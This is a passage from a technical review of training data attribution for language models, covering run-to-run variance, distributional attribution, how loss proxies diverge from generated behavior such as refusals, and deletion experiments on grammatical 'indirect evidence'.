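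where the averages are over training runs. A better attribution method can shrink the squared gap between the forecast and the average result, but the variance between runs stays the same whatever method one uses.

That variance can easily hide a real effect. Suppose a behavior rate has a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, roughly what one would infer from the factual queries in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. With one run per dataset, the two rates must differ by about 11 points to pass the 95% threshold. For a 2-point difference to pass, each dataset needs about 31 runs, even with no sampling noise from the prompts. Sharing a seed reduces that number only if training is smooth enough for the two runs to stay close together.

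Averaging over runs shows what usually happens, but it can hide an example's effect on how much the runs differ. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose predicting how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data. Suppose that every run with a certain example in the pool gives a model that abstains on half of the unanswerable questions. Without the example, half the runs give a model that abstains on 20% of them, and the other half give one that abstains on 80%. The average is the same, so a score for the average would be zero, but the difference would matter a great deal to a developer who trains only one model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that their approach finds examples that drastically change the distribution without necessarily changing its mean.

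They also show that influence functions arise from this framework as a limit of unrolled differentiation, which follows derivatives through the training steps, as MAGIC does. Because the derivation doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum, it gives influence functions a better theoretical basis for neural networks than the classical argument does, but individual retraining runs are still just as noisy.

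### Loss on fixed responses and what the model writes

All of these corrections improve the forecast of the proxy, but even a perfect forecast can be useless if the proxy doesn't change with the behavior.

A large drop in loss can leave a model's behavior unchanged. Suppose a model's answer to a harmful request depends on its first word, and the model gives a probability of 0.60 to a word that begins a compliant answer and 0.05 to "Sorry". If retraining raises the probability of "Sorry" to 0.10, the loss on that word falls by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. But if the model always writes its most probable word, it still complies. When the two words are nearly tied, a much smaller drop can change the answer. Raising the probability of "Sorry" from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers the loss by only 0.04 but turns compliance into refusal.

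Averaging the loss over a long response widens the gap between predicted and measured changes. In a 30-word refusal, the first word may determine whether the model refuses, while the other 29 only continue in the same style. Training data that lower the loss on each of those 29 words by 0.1 would lower the average loss by nearly 0.1 without changing the refusal rate, so influence scores computed on the whole response would make the data appear to teach refusal.

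Nayak and colleagues found a similar gap on target skills, where distance in the LESS ranking tracked query loss closely but accuracy less reliably. Li and colleagues attributed the poor results in their 2024 study partly to errors in approximating the inverse curvature and to fine-tuning that may not have converged. They thought a more fundamental cause was that a model's parameters can change without a change in its behavior. The gradient of the proxy is supposed to connect the two in the influence function, so their objection is strongest where the proxy is only loosely tied to what the model generates.

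Accuracy itself has no useful gradient, so it can't be the proxy. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a different team from the developers of BIDS, found a close substitute for grammar. They use pairs of nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical. If $m$ is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the other, the model is right whenever $m$ is positive. Their proxy is the logistic loss

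$$-\log \sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The gradient of $\log \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin by which the model gets a pair right, gives each pair a weight of $\sigma(-m)$. A pair the model gets right by a margin of 4 has a weight of 0.02, a tie has 0.5, and a pair it gets wrong by 4 has 0.98. The score therefore depends mostly on pairs that the model gets wrong or gets right by only a small margin.

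Contrasts of this kind, like those used for the planted backdoor and the bad career advice, suit behaviors that are a choice between two known responses. For a habit such as giving both sides of a dispute, a developer would first have to write convincing examples of answers that do this and answers that don't.

### Data that help without showing the behavior

Researchers often judge scores by whether the top-ranked examples look like the behavior. Sindlinger and colleagues found that this check can mislead. In the withholding experiments described earlier, they trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and withheld facts and four points of English grammar, such as the agreement between "boy" and "himself" in "The boy hurt himself".

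Withholding the sentences clearly affected accuracy on most of the grammar. At the largest size, accuracy on words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. For the queries where withholding changed whether the answer was right, the table gives the highest share of withheld sentences that any of the three influence methods had in its top ten.

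| Property | Withheld sentences among the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (quantifiers after "there") | 86% |
| Question structure, and words like "anymore" | up to 51% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on a public-domain corpus | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

BM25, the keyword search, found the sentences with "himself" and "herself" perfectly. That result is little evidence about influence, because matching those words is enough to find the sentences.

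Most of the other top-ranked sentences for grammar were still relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" also links a word to the boy's gender. The top-ranked sentences for facts were less clearly relevant. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of them named only one of the two things that a fact connects, such as Paris without France, and only 19% named both. A model may well learn some facts from how often single names occur. But 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a proper verb, such as a city followed by a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to their scaling of gradients to unit length, which gives a single name in a short text too much weight.

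Withholding the sentences about a fact also had little effect. Accuracy on facts that the training data supported fell by less than 4 points, so only 52 facts in one model and 261 in the other could be clearly traced to the withheld sentences. Some of those cases may be due to chance, because the study used one random seed.

Related sentences can rank near the top without having taught the model anything, so Dai and colleagues tested their effect by deleting them. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed from the ranking every sentence that hand-written rules identified as showing the phenomenon directly. They then deleted the 60,000 highest-scoring remaining sentences, about 2.5% of a Wikipedia corpus, and retrained a 67-million-parameter model from scratch.

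Their controls were unusually careful. They compared the selected sentences with random sets matched in length and word frequency, and with a set from a keyword search. Each retrained model used the same initial parameters and data order as the model it was compared with. They repeated everything with five initializations and tested on sentence pairs they had not used for scoring. The table covers the five phenomena that also had enough direct examples to delete a set of the same size.

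| Accuracy after deleting 60,000 sentences | Nothing deleted | Matched random | Keyword search | Random direct examples | Top-scoring indirect examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular and irregular plurals | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 64.2 |
| Agreement across a phrase such as "of lights" | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
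| Passives | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| "More than" and "at least" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 | 40.1 |

Deleting the top-scoring indirect sentences lowered accuracy more than random deletion did for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12. The effect was specific to each phenomenon, since deleting the sentences chosen for one typically lowered accuracy on another by only 0.3 points. This is among the best evidence that influence scores can find data whose importance isn't obvious.

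The table does not show that indirect examples matter more than direct ones, because Dai and colleagues chose the indirect examples by score and the direct ones at random. They also deleted only part of the direct evidence, as little as 13% for one phenomenon, and the rest may have been enough for the model to learn it.

Accuracy sometimes fell well below chance. On one construction with "herself", it fell from 55% to 6%, so the retrained model nearly always preferred the ungrammatical sentence. A model that had only lost evidence should have been left guessing. More likely, the deletion removed sentences that favored the right answer and left those that favored the wrong one, as a signed ranking is designed to do. The test sentences also come from templates, and Dai and colleagues caution that for phenomena the models had barely learned, deletion may only have changed the models' preferences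 on those templates.

For two phenomena, the researchers also tried deleting 20,000 sentences instead of 60,000. The extra loss of accuracy fell from 8.6 points to 5.4 for one and from 3.2 to 1.9 for the other. Deleting more sentences had a larger effect, as the scores predict, but the researchers warn that this doesn't show that scores predict the size of an effect.

The extra loss was generally larger where the original model was less accurate (rank correlation −0.78). Redundancy would produce this pattern, since a well-learned rule probably has so many supporting sentences that losing a few percent of the corpus hardly matters. Exceptions included the rule that "only" permits "ever", on which the models originally scored 82% but lost 42 points.

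Direct examples made up at most 34% of the 60,000 top-ranked sentences for any phenomenon, and under 19% for all but one. A benchmark that counted only direct examples as correct would have rated these scores poorly, even though deleting the sentences it counted as errors had a large effect. So a developer who deletes only the examples that openly show a behavior may leave in much of the training data that contributes to it.

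### Which cause fits which failure

If a deletion guided by influence scores does no better than a random one, but removing nearly all of the relevant data works, redundancy is the first explanation to suspect. The emergent misalignment experiments fit this pattern. Redundancy could also plausibly explain why Rosser and Lee could not remove broad assistant behaviors, but the results would look much the same if the starting model already had those behaviors. Larger deletions can't distinguish between these explanations, so the starting model has to be examined.

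If the scores rank groups of training examples correctly but removing them changes the model consistently more than predicted, the removed data probably supplied much of the loss's curvature. Koh and colleagues' Newton step would then predict the change better, and a large error would not be a reason to distrust the ranking.

When influence scores fail to predict the effect of small random deletions, even with the seed and data order fixed, the likely cause is a bad approximation of training. Redundancy and noise cannot explain the failure if MAGIC predicts the effect of the same deletions accurately. The results for Gemma-2B are the clearest example.

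Changes that reverse direction between checkpoints or seeds are more likely to be noise than evidence against the ranking. Luo and colleagues saw such reversals when they reweighted examples, and these may be noise too. Averaging over more seeds would show whether they are, because a real effect in the wrong direction would remain after the noise averaged out.

When loss on the query set is a poor proxy for the behavior, the loss changes as predicted but the behavior doesn't. The results on target skills partly fit this pattern. Many deletion experiments report only the behavior, so readers can't tell whether a poor proxy or something else caused the mismatch. Measuring the loss on the retrained model as well would take very little extra compute.
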